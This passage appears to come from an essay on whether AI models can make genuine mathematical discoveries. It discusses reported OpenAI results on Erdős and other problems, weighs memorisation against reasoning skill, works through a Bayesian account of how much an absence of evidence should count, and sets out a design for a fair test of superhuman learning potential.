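Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found it, still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the October results to prove correct or repairable but worries about those without Lean proofs. But even for results with Lean proofs, Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Even if a good share of the unchecked results are wrong, hundreds would probably still be correct.

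Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes how two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed an intermediate step in the November paper that OpenAI hadn't announced. The step appears to settle how large a circuit must be to check a list for repeated items, a question open since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anybody at the company had realised how important it was. The step still needs independent checking, but it makes Cowen's old quip easier to take seriously.

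### What the missing discoveries showed

The narrow claim that AI models had made no discoveries stayed true for about a year after Patel's question became well known. Anyone who concluded from this that such systems *couldn't* make discoveries was wrong.

The Erdős problems show how quickly this can change. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems, two to five at each, and all failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public page, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. At least five of the solved problems must have been among the 56 Astra tried. Its failures were therefore poor evidence about what another model could do a few weeks later, though they were good evidence about Astra with those budgets.

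But such discoveries don't show that the models of early 2025 had a hidden ability to make them. The models that succeeded were newer and trained differently. On the Erdős problems, GPT-5.5 had the same tools, library and budget as Astra and solved nothing, while Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts. So the difference lies in the models, and better questions alone would probably not have been enough. Somebody could settle the question for the older models by giving them the same problems with today's tools and a generous budget.

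Some of the confounders can be ruled out. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so running many copies doesn't explain them. About nine in ten of the problems yielded nothing worth publishing, so luck could explain a few results, but guessing a correct proof of a hard theorem is very unlikely.

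Memory and volume of training remain as possible explanations. A person who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on some 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 4,000 times as much. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much text its model was trained on, or how many mathematics problems it then practised on. The mathematicians who had failed at the problems it solved had read only a tiny fraction as much.

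The results are therefore good evidence of superhuman *skill* at some kinds of mathematics, and of superhuman potential given training on that scale. They don't show that the network could reason well before training, just as AlphaZero's victories don't show that it could play chess well before training. They also don't show that the network would learn more than a gifted student from the same reading, though it might, since nobody has tested this.

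Wolf's demand for new questions is also unresolved. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and that a small change to existing methods can be enough to solve a famous problem. Leech and colleagues rate one of the biggest October results, on the Riemann zeta function, as low in originality because it mainly makes two existing methods work together. But Infobae reports that several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific that they suspected the model had posed them. OpenAI did not reply when a magazine asked about this.

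It may take years to find out how many new ideas the proofs contain. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that human mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the proofs if they understood them. Until then, an important new concept could go unrecognised in the manuscripts, as the result about circuits did for ten days.

### How much silence should count

Silence is strong evidence against an ability only if the ability would probably have shown itself. Invented numbers make the difference clear.

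Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some mind has superhuman potential. Out of 1,000 minds like it, 200 would have the potential and 800 wouldn't. For now, suppose that only minds with the potential ever show the sign.

- **The sign would appear 90 percent of the time.** Of the 200, 180 show it and 20 stay silent. There are then 820 silent minds, and 20 of them have the potential, which is 2.4 percent.
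- **The sign would appear 20 percent of the time.** Now 40 show it and 160 stay silent. Of the 960 silent minds, 16.7 percent have the potential.

The same silence lowers the observer's belief from 20 percent to 2.4 in one case and only to 16.7 in the other. In general, with a starting belief p and a chance s that the sign would appear,

**belief after silence = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].**

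Weak evidence can add up. Suppose a mind with superhuman potential has a 20 percent chance of showing a sign of it on each of ten independent occasions. It would show no sign on any of them about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so seeing no sign on all ten is nearly as informative as seeing none on a single occasion where the chance was 90 percent. Fifty years of watching the same whales catch the same fish is closer to one occasion than to fifty, because the observations are not independent.

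Other causes of the sign matter more when it does appear. Suppose one in ten of the 800 minds without the potential shows the sign anyway, through memory or heavy practice. That adds 80 false signs. If only 40 minds with the potential show the sign, then only a third of all the minds that show it have the potential.

People who disagree about an argument from silence usually disagree about s. Patel assumes in his question that s was high for a mind that had read everything. Swanson's fish oil finding and Gwern's points about memory suggest it was much lower for a chatbot that mostly answered office questions. The argument about a whole society of orca geniuses is meant to show that s should be high for orcas, and it succeeds to the extent that cleverness would show in hunting. Before drawing a conclusion from silence, an observer should write down a value for s and the reason for it.

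### A fair test

A planned test is better because the testers can make s high. To find out whether an AI system has more potential for abstract reasoning than humans do, they would need a subject that is new to everybody, such as an algebra with five invented operations. They should write it after the system's training has ended and keep it off the internet. A second team should check that it isn't a familiar algebra with the symbols changed. Several such subjects would be better than one, since any single one might happen to suit the machine.

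Next, the testers state the learning budget. Every learner might get 200 worked examples, 50 chances to have an answer marked right or wrong, and 20 hours. The system runs as a single copy, without internet access, and gives one final answer to each problem. An hour of human time has no exact equivalent in computing, so the testers should publish results at several computing limits. If the system wins only at the highest limit, its advantage may come from speed.

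The human controls could be 50 mathematics students and 50 adults from other backgrounds, all paid for correct answers and not just for turning up. A hundred people are enough to show that a system is better than most people, but not that it is better than everyone. The best of a hundred is typically about 2.5 SD above the group's average. To support a claim about +6 SD, the testers would need to open the test to anyone in the world, provide the same lessons, and include problems that nobody solves.

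Testing after 10, 50 and 200 examples would show learning speed and whether anyone's progress is levelling off. The other signs need separate parts:

- For transfer, half the learners go on to a second invented subject that shares a hidden structure with the first, while the other half start the second subject cold.
- For problems beyond human reach, the final set runs from two-step problems to problems that none of the hundred people can solve.
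- For new concepts, everyone may keep notes, and the testers give the notes to fresh learners. If people who get the system's notes learn faster than people who get the best student's, its notation has captured something useful.

Matching what the learners knew beforehand is the hardest part. An existing language model has already read thousands of lifetimes' worth of text, so beating the students would show how well it learns after that reading, not its potential before training. A second version of the test would use a model trained from scratch on a human amount of language. BabyLM, a competition Alex Warstadt and colleagues set up in 2023, allows at most 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. If a model trained within that limit learned the invented algebra faster than the best 13-year-olds, the volume of its reading couldn't be the reason.

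The testers should also say beforehand what would count as failure. If a system learns no faster than the students from 200 examples, it has failed to show superhuman potential at that budget. Someone who still believes in its potential can name a larger budget, and the testers can repeat the test, giving the students the extra examples too.
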